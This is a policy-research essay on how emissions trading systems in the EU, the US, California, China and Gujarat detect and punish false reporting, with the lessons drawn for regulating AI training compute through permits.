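The EU's system covers power stations, factories, airlines and, since 2024, shipping companies. Operators must report a year's emissions by 31 March of the next year and surrender allowances by 30 September. An operator without enough allowances for its January emissions therefore has up to 21 months to get them before it is in violation. That delay is harmless for carbon dioxide, which does its damage over decades, but it would be far too long for enforcing rules on an AI training run.

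According to the European Commission's *On the functioning of the European carbon market in 2024* (2025), operators responsible for over 99 percent of emissions from power, manufacturing and aviation met their obligations on time. Shipping companies surrendered more than 99 percent of the allowances they owed in their first year. (A report on 2025 followed on 9 November 2026, as InfoEUROPA's *Mercado europeo del carbono en 2025* (2026) records.)

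The 99 percent is a share of emissions, not of operators. Installations, the system's term for power stations and factories, emitted about 1,033 million tonnes in 2024. One percent of that is about 10.3 million tonnes, more than 400 small installations emitting 25,000 tonnes each would produce. Several hundred small installations could therefore fail to comply without pulling the rate below 99 percent.

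The European Commission's *Technical information* (2025), the annex to its report, counts 8,704 installations and 393 aircraft operators. National authorities fined 31 of the installations (0.4 percent) and 11 of the aircraft operators (2.8 percent) for surrendering too few allowances.

The fine for each missing tonne is €100, adjusted for inflation, and the operator must still hand over the missing allowance. Allowances sold at auction for an average of about €65 in 2024 (total revenue divided by the number sold). An operator that is short can therefore pay about €65 per tonne to comply, or eventually pay at least €165. Allowances are also easy to find. The Brussels Times' *EU carbon market surplus triggers permit reduction, cutting auction volumes* puts the surplus in circulation in 2025 at 1.02 billion, roughly a year of emissions from all installations. Most unresolved shortfalls therefore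 probably come from firms that have run out of cash or made a mistake.

The total value of the fines is less clear. The European Commission reports 47 infringements of installations' emissions obligations in 12 countries, which led to 36 penalties totalling €476.5 million. These figures aren't limited to excess emissions, and they don't match the count of fines for excess emissions. Romania, for example, fined seven installations for excess emissions but isn't among the 12 countries. Even if the whole sum came from fines of €100 per missing allowance, it would cover fewer than 5 million tonnes, or about 0.5 percent of installations' emissions.

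### How Europe tests the reports

Only 274 European installations, or 3.2 percent, measure any of their emissions continuously in the chimney. The rest mostly calculate them from what they burn or process. For a coal-fired power station, the calculation is roughly

emissions = tonnes of coal × energy per tonne × carbon dioxide per unit of energy

A power station that burns a million tonnes of coal emits 2.37 million tonnes of carbon dioxide if the coal contains 25 gigajoules of energy per tonne and releases 0.0946 tonnes of carbon dioxide per gigajoule. Even if the scales and the coal deliveries are in order, the operator could understate the energy content by 2 percent and surrender about 47,000 fewer allowances, worth €3.1 million at the 2024 price.

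Verifiers must reach "reasonable assurance" that a report contains no material misstatement. EU rules set the materiality level at 2 percent of reported emissions for installations that emit more than 500,000 tonnes a year and at 5 percent for smaller ones. The example station's report could therefore be wrong by about 47,000 tonnes before the error counted as material. Operators must also correct any smaller errors that the verifier points out, but verifiers plan their samples and tests to catch material errors, so smaller ones are more likely to go undetected. Nuclear inspectors face a similar limit when they check the material accounts of a large plutonium plant.

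Verifiers normally visit each site every year. They can skip visits to some small or simple installations, but not, for example, when they check an operator for the first time or haven't visited for two years. In exceptional circumstances they may visit by video link, which authorities approved for 27 installations and 46 aircraft operators in 2024.

The operator chooses and pays the verifier, who may fear losing a client by being strict. National accreditation bodies supervise verifiers to counter this. In 2024, there were 94 accredited verifiers for installations, and the accreditation bodies suspended one and expelled none. Five countries recorded a total of 50 breaches of the rules by verifiers, 40 of them in Croatia and Finland. Verifiers in those two countries may well be less careful, but it is at least as likely that officials there check more closely or record more of the breaches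 they find.

National authorities can also examine the reports themselves, and their practice varies widely. The next table uses the figures for installations from the European Commission's annex.

| Share of reports analysed in detail, 2024 | Countries |
|---|---|
| 5–10% | Sweden, Belgium, Bulgaria |
| 20–30% | Austria, Germany, France |
| 45–72% | Czechia, Greece, Denmark |
| 95–100% | Ireland, Poland, the Netherlands, Norway, Finland, Portugal and nine others, including Northern Ireland |
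| No figure | Spain, Italy, Hungary, Latvia, Romania, Slovenia |

The annex doesn't define "detailed analysis", so analysing 100 percent of reports in one country may involve less work per report than analysing 30 percent in another. The number of rejected reports suggests that it does. Authorities rejected 37 reports that verifiers had already examined. France rejected 30 of them, although it analysed only 30 percent of its reports in detail, while Finland, the Netherlands and Norway analysed every report and rejected none. Officials in those three countries may settle problems informally before a rejection becomes necessary, or they may not look as closely.

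An authority can also replace an operator's figure with its own conservative estimate if the report is late, the verifier can't approve it, or it breaks the monitoring rules. In 2024, authorities in 12 countries did this for 62 installations, well under 1 percent of the total. Of their 87 estimates, 54 were for earlier years, so some emissions reports stay unsettled long after the surrender deadline.

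EU law doesn't require national authorities to inspect installations. Eighteen countries, not including Germany or Italy, reported inspections in 2024. The European Commission's reports don't give the number of visits, so they can't be used to calculate how often installations are inspected. The European Court of Auditors, the EU's external auditor, examined the years up to 2012 in *The integrity and implementation of the EU ETS* (2015) and found that national authorities' controls were inconsistent, including their use of site inspections. The rules on monitoring and verification have since become more uniform, but the 2024 figures show that the authorities' own checks have not.

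### Two rulings on the automatic penalty

Two judgments by the EU's Court of Justice show that the law treats an open shortfall differently from a report that is too low. In 2013, the court ruled that two Swedish companies in the Billerud paper group had to pay the full penalty for missing the surrender deadline, even though they had enough allowances in their accounts, and that national judges couldn't reduce it. The companies had blamed the missed deadline on an internal administrative failure.

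The 2015 case concerned Nordzucker, a German sugar producer that had surrendered an allowance for every tonne in its verified report. The German authority later found that the report understated emissions and fined the company about €107,000. The court decided that the automatic penalty doesn't apply when an operator has covered its verified emissions on time and the error is discovered only after the deadline. It left penalties for faulty reports to national law.

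The €100 fine therefore deters firms from leaving a shortfall open, but does much less to deter them from hiding one. If the chance of detection is 10 percent and an allowance costs €65, a national fine must be at least €585 to deter an operator from hiding a tonne of emissions, by the penalty formula for a firm that loses its gain. Without a national fine, an operator that understates its emissions risks only having to buy the allowances later.

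### Meters in the US Acid Rain Program

The United States required much stricter measurement when Congress created a market in sulphur dioxide allowances in 1990. The Acid Rain Program began in 1995 with the dirtiest coal-fired power stations. Its rules require coal-burning units to install instruments in the chimney that record the concentration of sulphur dioxide and the flow of gas. Operators send the hourly data to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) every quarter, and software checks them for gaps, impossible values and inconsistencies.

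The hourly emissions in pounds are

1.66 × 10⁻⁷ × concentration (parts per million) × gas flow (cubic feet per hour)

A unit that releases 60 million cubic feet of gas an hour, with a sulphur dioxide concentration of 500 parts per million, emits about 4,980 pounds (2.5 US tons) of sulphur dioxide an hour.

An instrument in a hot, dirty chimney drifts, so the rules require regular tests. Every day the operator feeds in gas of a known concentration and checks the reading. Every quarter it repeats the test at three different concentrations. Once or twice a year a testing team measures the chimney gas with separate equipment, at least nine times, and compares the results with the monitor's readings. The comparison gives a relative accuracy, which must normally be 10 percent or better:

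relative accuracy = (average difference + margin for chance) ÷ average of the separate measurements

For nine runs, the margin is 2.306 × s/√9, where s is the standard deviation of the differences. If the testing team finds an average of 500 parts per million, the monitor averages 480, and s is 15, then the margin is 11.5 and the relative accuracy is (20 + 11.5)/500, or 6.3 percent. The monitor passes, but it reads low by 20, which is more than chance would explain. The operator must therefore multiply its later readings by 1 + 20/480, or about 1.042. There is no matching downward correction for a monitor that reads high, so its operator has a reason to repair it.

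A monitor can also stop working, and an operator might welcome a failure when emissions are high. The EPA's substitute-data rules fill the gap with a value that rises as the share of the unit's operating hours with valid data falls. In the example, the readings on either side of the gap average 400 parts per million. Over the last 720 valid hours, the 90th percentile is 600, the 95th is 700 and the maximum is 900. The highest level the unit could possibly reach is 2,000.

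| Hours with valid data | Value for a short gap | Value for a longer gap | A 48-hour gap in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% or more | Average of the hours before and after (up to 24 hours) | That average or the 90th percentile, whichever is higher | 600 |
| 90–95% | Average of the hours before and after (up to 8 hours) | That average or the 95th percentile, whichever is higher | 700 |
| 80–90% | Highest of the last 720 valid hours | The same | 900 |
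| Below 80% | Highest the unit could emit | The same | 2,000 |

If the unit emitted 400 throughout, a poor record would make the operator surrender five times as many allowances as its emissions in those hours required, so repairing the monitor is cheaper. The rules are weakest for short gaps at units with good records, because an operator could switch off both the monitor and the scrubber (the equipment that removes sulphur) for a few hours and fill in clean values. A unit with a scrubber may therefore use the ordinary values only if other records show that the scrubber was working.

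An auditor who finds a gap in the records normally has to prove that something happened during it. Under substitute-data rules, the operator pays for the gap automatically, and no one has to decide whether it was deliberate. A compute regulator could likewise count unlogged chip-hours as training at full speed.

The penalty is also automatic. An operator short of allowances owes $2,000 per missing ton, adjusted for inflation since 1990 (about $3,000 by 2005), and loses the same number of allowances from the next year's supply. Allowances cost between $100 and $200 for most of the first decade, so a shortfall cost at least ten times as much as complying.

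EPA's records show that all 445 participating units complied in 1995, and that compliance has been complete or very nearly complete since. Compliance was not difficult in the early years, because firms with spare allowances had no shortfall to hide. In 1995 the units had 8.7 million allowances but emitted only 5.3 million tons, partly because low-sulphur coal had become cheaper to transport.

### RECLAIM's yearly audits

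In 1994, the South Coast Air Quality Management District, which regulates air quality in the Los Angeles area, started the Regional Clean Air Incentives Market (RECLAIM) for trading emissions of nitrogen and sulphur oxides. It began with about 390 facilities, including refineries, power stations and factories. The largest sources must have continuous monitors, while smaller ones can use fuel meters and standard emission rates. Each year, the district's staff audit every facility's emissions and publish the results in a report.

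Auditors check every RECLAIM facility every year, so the published results don't depend on which facilities are sampled, which is unusual among regulatory programmes. In a typical recent year, they found that roughly one facility in twenty had emitted more nitrogen oxides than its allocated and purchased credits covered. In the first years, the share was around one in ten.

Many of these cases begin with a mistake in the emissions report rather than a decision to pollute without credits. A facility may use the wrong emission rate, leave out a piece of equipment or apply the missing-data rules incorrectly. Suppose a factory holds credits for 100,000 pounds and reports emissions of 98,000. Its monitor was out of order for 200 hours, and the factory reported its usual 10 pounds an hour for that period. The auditor finds that the rules required 25 pounds an hour and adds 3,000 pounds. The factory's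 emissions now exceed its credits by 1,000 pounds, and it is too late to buy more credits for that year.

The EU's statistics would probably have counted the same factory as compliant, since it had covered all the emissions it reported. The EU's 99 percent is also weighted by emissions, while RECLAIM's 95 percent counts each facility equally. RECLAIM's lower figure results partly from audits that correct the reports before regulators decide who complied, so it doesn't show that Californian firms cheat more.

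RECLAIM's audits still don't provide a detection rate. If audits find 5 percent of facilities over their allocations, the true share is 5.6 percent when audits detect 90 percent of such cases, and 8.3 percent when they detect only 60 percent. Only a repeat audit or a test seeded with known violations could distinguish between these possibilities.

The market's hardest test came during California's electricity crisis in 2000, when old gas-fired power stations ran far more than usual and needed credits for the nitrogen oxides they emitted. The average price of credits rose from roughly $4,000 a ton in 1999 to more than $40,000. Total emissions exceeded the supply of credits by nearly a fifth, so the facilities could not all have complied. In 2001, the district took the large power producers out of the main market, ordered them to install pollution controls and let them pay $15,000 for each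 ton they couldn't cover with credits.

The auditors recorded the excess emissions, so measurement had not failed. But RECLAIM's penalties were less certain than the Acid Rain Program's. The district deducted excess emissions from later allocations but settled fines case by case. Even an automatic fine could not have created the missing credits, though it might have persuaded power companies to install controls sooner.

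### Falsified coal tests in China

China opened its national carbon market in July 2021 with 2,162 power companies, which had until the end of the year to surrender allowances for their 2019 and 2020 emissions. The Ministry of Ecology and Environment announced that they had surrendered 99.5 percent of the allowances they owed. From October to December 2021, the ministry's inspectors were collecting evidence that some of the emissions reports were false.

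Chinese power stations calculate their emissions from how much coal they burn and how much carbon it contains. Plants were supposed to have coal samples tested regularly. Those that didn't had to use a default value of 0.03356 tonnes of carbon per gigajoule, well above the typical value for steam coal of about 0.0267. The default worked like the American substitute-data rules and was meant to make plants do the tests.

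The default also made false tests valuable. For a plant with real emissions of 5 million tonnes, it would raise reported emissions to about 6.3 million. At the 2021 price of around 50 yuan an allowance, the difference was worth about 60 million yuan. A plant that had skipped its tests in 2019 could no longer sample the coal it had burned, but it could still obtain a false laboratory report. The fine for false reporting at the time was at most 30,000 yuan. Even if a plant also lost its whole gain when caught, the fine could deter it only if the chance of detection was above 99.9 percent.

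The first public case came in July 2021, when officials in Inner Mongolia announced that a power producer in Ordos had submitted altered coal test reports. From October to December, the ministry sent 31 teams to examine companies that advised power stations, tested their coal or verified their reports, along with the power stations that used them. In March 2022 it published four cases as a warning:

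- Zhongtan Nengtou, a consultancy, had altered test reports and told clients how to prepare false coal samples.
- Liaoning Dongmei, a testing institute, had issued false coal test reports.
- SinoCarbon, one of the country's best-known carbon consultancies, had produced unreliable verification reports.
- Qingdao Xinuo, a verification company, had also failed to carry out its checks properly.

Ordinary verification had passed many of these reports, and some of the verifiers were at fault. A second verifier of the same kind would probably have passed the same forged laboratory report. The ministry had more success because it started from the service companies. A single laboratory or consultancy works for many power stations, so once inspectors had evidence of one forged report, they knew which other clients to visit. Provincial governments, not the power stations, generally hired the verifiers,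 so changing who pays them would not have been enough to prevent the problem.

The ministry then cut the default value by 8 percent in 2022, to 0.03085, which reduced the gain from a forged test but didn't remove it. Plants now have to upload their main data and supporting records every month, which leaves them less time to invent a missing test. Officials at several levels of government review these uploads. In 2023 China's highest court and its chief prosecutors confirmed that people who provide false emissions tests or verification reports can face criminal charges.

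National regulations that took effect in May 2024 raised the fines. A company that falsifies its data now loses the illegal gain and pays a fine of five to ten times that amount, with a minimum of 500,000 yuan. By the same penalty formula, a fine of five times the gain deters false reporting if the chance of detection is above 17 percent, and a fine of ten times does so above 9 percent. Those are realistic levels for an active inspectorate. But the regulator has to estimate the gain to set the fine, and a court may count only the part that the regulator can prove.

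The four cases show that some reports were false even though the recorded compliance rate was 99.5 percent. They don't show how common falsification was, because the ministry chose targets it suspected and published the cases as examples.

### What produces a rate near 100 percent

All four systems have reported high compliance, under very different conditions:

| System | Main way of measuring | Penalty for an open shortfall | Recorded compliance |
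|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Calculation from fuel and materials | Automatic, €100 a tonne (indexed) plus the missing allowances | Over 99% of emissions |
| US Acid Rain Program | Continuous monitors | Automatic, $2,000 a ton in 1990 dollars plus the missing allowances | 100% or nearly so |
| RECLAIM | Continuous monitors at the largest sources | Fine set case by case, plus a deduction from later allocations | About 95% of facilities in recent years |
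| China, first period | Calculation from coal tests | At most 30,000 yuan plus a cut in later allowances | 99.5% of allowances owed |

Automatic penalties seem to keep uncovered emissions rare even when allowances become expensive. The EU allowance price rose from about €5 in 2013 to more than €80 in 2022, and operators responsible for over 99 percent of emissions still complied. The price of US sulphur allowances briefly reached about $1,600 in late 2005 without widespread defaults. In both cases, missing the deadline cost more than buying an allowance.

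China's result shows that a high compliance rate doesn't require strong penalties. According to the ministry, 847 companies were short of allowances in the first period, by a total of 188 million tonnes. That was only about 2 percent of the emissions the market covered over those two years, and allowances were cheap. Many of the companies were also state-owned, so their managers had reasons to comply beyond the fine. The American programme also began with a large surplus of allowances, so its 1995 record doesn't show how much of the compliance was due to penalties.

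Metering hardly affects the compliance rate. Only 3 percent of installations in the EU system measure emissions continuously, compared with nearly every coal-fired unit in the Acid Rain Program, yet both programs report compliance rates close to 100 percent. Meters help regulators check whether reported emissions are accurate. Better meters or stricter audits might therefore lower the compliance rate at first by exposing hidden shortfalls. Meter readings can also be misleading because operators run the meters, and researchers have had to use independent measurements to determine how reliable reports are, with or without continuous metering.

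These records support using a detection probability close to 1 in a model of compute permits if a firm openly reports more computation than its permits cover and a registry compares the two numbers. They do not provide a probability for a firm that underreports its computation.

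## Experiments and independent measurements of false reporting

Finding out how often firms hide violations requires checking their reports against a second measurement. Economists have done this with independent inspectors and satellites, and have also run small permit markets in laboratories, where they know every violation. The most detailed evidence comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where the pollution regulator let researchers change the rules for randomly chosen plants.

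### Who pays the auditor

Since 1996, Gujarat has required plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly audit. The plant hires a private firm, which visits three times a year, measures air and water pollution and sends the results to the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. An auditor that files false reports can lose its certificate, but the board considered the audits unreliable and barely reviewed them. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) on average for an audit. A proper audit of a typical textile plant would have cost about 40,000 rupees, so some auditors probably skipped measurements and made up the results.

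Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement on 473 plants over two years. They left 240 plants under the old system and changed four things for the other 233:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees.
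- Engineering colleges repeated 20 percent of the auditors' readings without warning the plant, usually about ten days after the audit.
- In the second year, pay depended on how well an auditor's readings matched the repeats. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Late in the second year, the colleges also rechecked a sample of plants under the old system, where auditors did not expect rechecks. The rechecks found 55.7 percent of readings within the legal limit, while the auditors had reported 84.5 percent, so about 29 percent of the auditors' readings falsely showed compliance. The gap was widest for dust from boiler chimneys, where auditors reported 7 percent of plants over the limit and the rechecks found 59 percent. Auditors also tended to choose similar numbers, placing 73 percent of their dust readings between 75 and 100 percent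 of the limit, compared with 19 percent of the rechecks.

These averages give a rough per-audit detection rate, which the official compliance records could not. Under the old system, 44.3 percent of readings were actually over the limit and auditors reported 15.5 percent, so they caught at most 35 percent of violations (15.5/44.3). Under the new system, the same calculation gives at most 86 percent (33.1/38.5). These are upper bounds because any false alarms among the reported violations would lower the detection rate. For dust under the old system, the upper bound is 12 percent.

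In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once. The same firm reported higher pollution where a central fund paid it and colleges checked its work, so the false reporting came from the system rather than the auditors. Overall, the reform cut false reports of compliance by about 80 percent.

Pollution also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations on average compared with plants under the old system. Nearly all of the reduction came from water pollution and from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the limit rose by less than 3 percentage points, which could be due to chance. Duflo and colleagues attribute this pattern to how the board punishes violations. When the board acted on a reading less than 1.5 times the limit, it threatened closure or cut off the plant's electricity or water less than 10 percent of the time, compared with more than 70 percent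 for readings above ten times the limit. A slightly dirty plant therefore risked little by reporting honestly, and only the worst polluters had a strong reason to clean up.

Every plant in the reformed group got all four changes, so the experiment does not show which mattered most. Reported pollution jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when accuracy pay began, which suggests that the money had an effect of its own. Surprise rechecks may also have had an effect, since auditors became more accurate at old-system plants once one of their clients there had received one. Higher pay alone would probably have achieved little, since an auditor could have kept the extra money and continued to invent readings.

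There are other reasons for caution. The old-system plants that the colleges rechecked were not a random sample, because the researchers favoured those whose auditors also worked under the new system. About 30 percent of plants in both groups filed no audit in a given year, and these may have included some of the worst polluters. The experiment also lasted only two years, and the colleges might eventually have started colluding with the auditors. Still, the researchers tentatively estimated that the reform cost $1,300 per plant, including the equipment that plants bought to reduce pollution, and brought benefits of $7,300. According to 3ie, which funded the work, the board responded by starting to change its rules to make audits independent.

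### Doubling the number of inspections

The board also sends its own inspectors, and the same four economists tested the effect of more frequent inspections. In *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018) randomly split 960 plants into two equal groups and roughly doubled the inspection rate in one of them, from about one and a half visits a year to about three. Officials who decided on warnings and penalties did not know which group a plant belonged to.

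The extra inspections achieved little. The *Supplement to "The Value of Regulatory Discretion"* gives results for plants that had not received a separate reminder letter, which had no measurable effect. At the end of the experiment, 59.5 percent of readings were within the limit at plants without extra inspections. The share was about 2.5 percentage points higher at plants with them, a difference roughly the size of the standard error. Average pollution was also 0.016 standard deviations lower at the plants with extra inspections, which is practically no change.

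Duflo and colleagues think the random visits went to the wrong plants. Inspectors found violations on these visits, but fewer extreme ones than on visits they chose themselves, and the board reserves its costly penalties for extreme violations. The researchers find that when inspectors choose which plants to visit, half of the plants receive less than one visit a year, while those the inspectors expect to be dirtiest may receive ten.

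Suppose 10 of 100 plants are extreme polluters and the inspectors, going by smell, complaints and old records, suspect 20 plants, including 6 of the 10. Visiting the 20 suspects would find six extreme polluters, while 20 random visits would find two on average. The inspectors would do three times as well as chance even though most of their suspicions are wrong. In the economists' model of the Gujarat regulator, visits that inspectors choose also reduce pollution three times as much as the same number of random visits. That figure comes from a simulation fitted to the experiment, so it deserves less confidence than the direct comparison. According to the model, the inspectors also know little about how much each plant pollutes, and better monitoring would reduce emissions.

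Officials often did not act on the violations they found. The researchers used the board's files to follow each case step by step. Even after a reading of more than five times the limit, officials took no action at that step about 70 percent of the time. When they did act, it could take months. One plant's file begins with an inspection in September 2008. The board ordered the plant to close in January 2009, found its new equipment inadequate after two more inspections, ordered it to close again in May and accepted its improvements in late June. Settling the case took four inspections and more than nine months. The first order came four months after the first inspection, by which time some AI training runs would have finished.

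The experiment chose plants for extra visits at random instead of letting inspectors choose them, so it did not test random timing. Inspectors can target suspicious plants and still keep the dates secret, which combines the benefit of targeting with the advantage of surprise in game-theoretic models.

### Permits and meters in Surat

In 2019 the board set up a market in permits to emit dust and other fine particles in and around Surat, a textile city in Gujarat. Greenstone, Pande and colleagues evaluated it in a randomised trial, reported in *Can Pollution Markets Work in Developing Countries?* (2025). According to Audioboom's podcast page *Reducing air pollution*, the sample was about 300 coal-burning plants, most of them textile makers, and the researchers randomly assigned half to the market. The others stayed under the old rules, which set the same pollution concentration limit for every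 plant. Plants in both groups had continuous monitors in their chimneys.

Plants in the market actively traded permits. Greenstone, Pande and colleagues (2023) write in an earlier version of the paper that plants obtained enough permits to meet their obligations "almost perfectly". Plants in the market emitted 20 to 30 percent less than the comparison plants. *Can Pollution Markets Work in Developing Countries?* uses plants' bids for permits to estimate that trading cut the cost of reducing pollution by 11 percent for the same level of emissions. Plants that found it expensive to cut emissions could buy permits from plants that could do so more cheaply. Greenstone and colleagues find that extending the market to all 906 plants in Surat that burn solid fuel would bring benefits at least 25 times the costs, mainly because fewer people would die from air pollution.

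"Suddenly, everyone's monitors started working", Greenstone told Think Global Health. Plants had owned the monitors before, but little had depended on the data. This suggests that a compute regulator that requires firms to install logging equipment may get little usable data until the firms' permits depend on that data.

Like the official rates from Europe and the United States, the near-perfect compliance rate only measures whether plants held enough permits for the emissions they reported. The fall in emissions is stronger evidence, since the comparison plants had the same kind of monitor. But plants in the market paid for every kilogram their monitors recorded, which gave them a new reason to make the monitors read low. The result therefore partly depends on how well the board kept the monitors calibrated.

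The market may not work as well elsewhere. Abinaya Sekar, an air quality researcher at the Health Effects Institute, praised the project but told Think Global Health that she doubts other parts of India can easily repeat it, and pollution boards in several states are badly short of staff. *India pioneers emissions market for particulate matter*, an article on the news site SciDev.Net, reports that Gujarat is nonetheless setting up a second market in Ahmedabad and that neighbouring Maharashtra is preparing one for sulphur dioxide.

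### Laboratory permit markets

Laboratory experiments let researchers set the chance that a violator will be caught, which they don't know and can rarely change in a real market. The economists James Murphy and John Stranlund recruited people to play firms that earn money from production, emit pollution and trade permits. Players knew the chance of an audit and the fine for each missing permit, and could choose to hold fewer permits than they needed. They kept their winnings, so they could make real money by cheating.

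Theory makes a simple prediction for a player who cares only about the average payoff. The player should leave emissions uncovered until the expected fine for one more missing permit equals the price of a permit:

permit price = chance of an audit × fine for the last missing permit

For example, suppose the fine rises with the size of the violation, so that a player short by v permits is fined 10 + 4v for the last one (these numbers are invented). At a permit price of 13 and an audit chance of 50 percent, the player's best shortage is 4 permits, because the fine for the fourth is 26 and half of that equals the permit price. If the audit chance rises to 70 percent and the price stays at 13, the best shortage drops to about 2. But players who want to cheat less need more permits, and their demand raises the price. If it rises to 15.4, the best shortage is 3, and about half of the effect of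 the extra audits is lost.

In an experiment reported in *Direct and market effects of enforcing emissions trading programs*, Murphy and Stranlund (2006) found that stricter enforcement reduced violations directly but also raised the permit price, which offset part of the reduction. A model of compute permits that varies the audit rate but holds the permit price fixed would therefore overstate how much audits reduce violations.

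The formula also implies that all players should be short by the same number of permits, however expensive it is for them to cut emissions, because they all face the same permit price and the same expected fine. In a 2007 experiment, *A laboratory investigation of compliance behavior under tradable emissions rights*, Murphy and Stranlund confirmed that violations did not depend on the cost of cutting emissions. They also found that players who needed to buy permits cheated more than players who had some to sell, which the theory had not predicted. Perhaps paying for a missing permit feels worse than giving up the money from selling a spare one, although the two cost the same.

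In both experiments, the fine was for holding too few permits. In *An experimental analysis of compliance in dynamic emissions markets*, Stranlund, Murphy and Spraggon (2011) added self-reporting and let players save permits for later rounds. High fines for a permit shortage did little to deter violations here. Underreporting hides a shortage, as it does in the European market, so the enforcer mainly had to get players to report truthfully.

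These experiments estimate how people respond to a known detection probability. They do not estimate the probability itself, because the experimenter sets it and laboratory audits never miss anything. The stakes are also small. A company with billions of dollars at risk has lawyers and engineers working on the decision, and it has to guess its chance of being caught. The direction of the effects should carry over to real markets better than their size.

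### Comparing reports with other measurements

China's first carbon markets were regional pilots in which firms reported their own emissions and an outside verifier then checked them. *Integrity of firms' emissions reporting in China's early carbon markets* (Da Zhang and colleagues, 2019) compares the reported and verified figures for Beijing and Hubei. In Beijing, the average discrepancy between a firm's report and the verified figure fell from 17 percent in 2012 to 4 percent in 2014 and 2015. In Hubei, it was already fairly small and changed little.

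The discrepancy between reported and verified figures measures how much verifiers corrected. It would equal the true error in firms' reports only if verifiers found every mistake and made none. The forged coal tests that inspectors uncovered in 2021 had passed verification, so a verified figure can be wrong even when it matches the firm's. The discrepancies also don't show how many firms lied. Firms in 2012 were new to carbon accounting, and some would have misunderstood which equipment to include. The drop from 17 to 4 percent within a few years looks more like learning than a sudden rise in honesty, though firms that learned the rules also learned what verifiers check, so some may have become better at hiding false figures.

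Valerie Karplus and colleagues (2018), in *Quantifying coal power plant responses to tighter SO2 emissions standards in China*, used independent satellite measurements to test the continuous monitors in power station chimneys. From July 2014, existing coal plants in most of China had to keep sulphur dioxide below 200 milligrams per cubic metre of exhaust gas, or below 50 in "key regions" around large cities. The monitors showed sulphur dioxide concentrations falling by about 14 percent on average when the limits took effect, and a NASA satellite recorded how much of the gas was in the air above the plants.

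The satellite data broadly supported the monitor readings outside the key regions. Inside those regions, the monitors showed large reductions, but the satellite data showed no matching fall. Plants therefore seem to have reported least truthfully where the new rule was hardest to meet. Continuous measurement did not prevent this, since each plant ran its own monitor.

The comparison is imperfect because a chimney monitor measures the concentration of sulphur dioxide in the exhaust, while a satellite measures the total amount in the air over an area many kilometres wide, which may include other factories. A plant could also dilute its exhaust with extra air, which lowers the concentration without reducing the amount of sulphur dioxide. The study therefore tests whether a reported improvement happened across a group of plants, but it can't show which plant falsified its readings or what share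 of readings were false.

### When polluters know the schedule

Many air quality monitors in the United States collect particles on a filter that someone has to change by hand and send to a laboratory. To save money, the Environmental Protection Agency allows many of these monitors to run only one day in six, and it publishes the schedule in advance. In *Unwatched Pollution*, Eric Zou (2021) used satellite measurements of airborne particles, which exist for both monitored and unmonitored days, to test whether the air is cleaner on monitored days.

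The air over these monitors was about 1.6 percent cleaner on monitored days. Weather and the working week can't easily explain this, because monitoring every six days falls on a different day of the week each time. Zou found no such pattern around monitors that run every day, and it disappeared where the authorities had shut down a monitor that ran every sixth day. The gap was larger when pollution was high and an area was most at risk of breaking the federal standard. Cities also issued more air quality warnings on monitored days, which suggests that some local officials timed their requests to drive less or burn less to coincide with monitoring.

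An average gap of 1.6 percent is small, since pollution that is 1.6 percent higher on the other five days would make the monitored days understate the true average by only about 1.3 percent. But this gap is averaged over whole areas, including drivers and households that don't know the schedule, so a factory that did adjust its output may have changed it by far more. A company that controls its own machines could respond even more sharply. If it knew that an auditor would read its power meters every sixth day, it could pause an illegal training run on those days and lose only a sixth of its computing time.

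Zou's result is the most direct evidence here that a predictable schedule changes behaviour, but plants in Gujarat also knew when audits would happen. Auditors in both groups arranged their visits with the plant in advance, so a plant could run its filters or burn less fuel that day. The college engineers came without notice. Some of the difference between their readings and the auditors' may therefore come from plants cutting their emissions for the audit rather than from auditors reporting falsely.

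### More visits or better ones

The seven studies estimate different things, and only the first gives anything close to a per-audit detection rate.

| Study | What it estimates | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Duflo and colleagues, 2013 | Share of violations that auditors report | At most 35% under the old system and 86% under the new |
| Duflo and colleagues, 2018 | Effect of twice as many inspections, with the extra ones at random | Slightly better compliance, almost no change in pollution |
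| Greenstone and colleagues, 2025 | Effect of a metered permit market | Emissions 20–30% lower, permits cover nearly all metered emissions |
| Murphy and Stranlund | Response to a known audit chance and fine | Fewer violations, partly offset by a higher permit price |
| Zhang and colleagues | Errors that verifiers correct | 17% falling to 4% in Beijing |
| Karplus and colleagues | Whether a reported improvement took place | Yes under looser limits, no sign of it under the strictest |
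| Zou | Effect of a known monitoring schedule | Air 1.6% cleaner on monitored days |

The two Gujarat experiments allow the closest comparison because they ran at the same time, under the same regulator and partly at the same plants. In the audit reform, auditors visited each plant three times a year and colleges repeated a fifth of the readings, which added about 0.6 visits per plant per year. The reform cut pollution by 0.21 standard deviations. The inspection experiment added about 1.5 visits per plant per year and had almost no effect on pollution. The margins of error overlap, so this doesn't prove that the audit reform worked better, but it makes it hard to argue that the number of visits matters most.

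Both experiments also show the importance of finding the worst offenders. Honest audits identified very dirty plants, which the board was willing to punish, and those were the plants that cleaned up. The random inspections mostly found small violations, which the board tended to ignore. A regulator with money for one improvement would probably gain more from properly paying its auditors and rechecking their work than from sending them out twice as often, provided that it acts on what they find.

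The evidence that unpredictable timing works on its own is weaker. Zou shows that polluters respond to a known calendar, but none of these studies compared announced and unannounced audits of otherwise identical plants. The surprise rechecks in Gujarat were introduced together with new pay and new auditors. However, keeping dates secret takes little effort and the theory behind it is sound, so a regulator has few reasons to wait for a better experiment.

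### From small plants to a few large companies

The plants in the audit experiment were small or medium-sized, with less than about $2 million in capital. AI companies that can train the largest models are much richer, and there are only a few of them. Duflo and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to other industries or countries. Some of their findings should still apply to AI companies, but the percentages probably will not.

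The conflict of interest is likely to carry over to audits of AI computing, and may be worse there. An auditor in Gujarat who lost one plant as a client could find another. If five companies buy nearly all audits of large training runs, losing one client could cost an audit firm a fifth of its business. Duflo and colleagues cite a study by Strobl and Xia that compared credit ratings of the same companies from two agencies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the company-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake.

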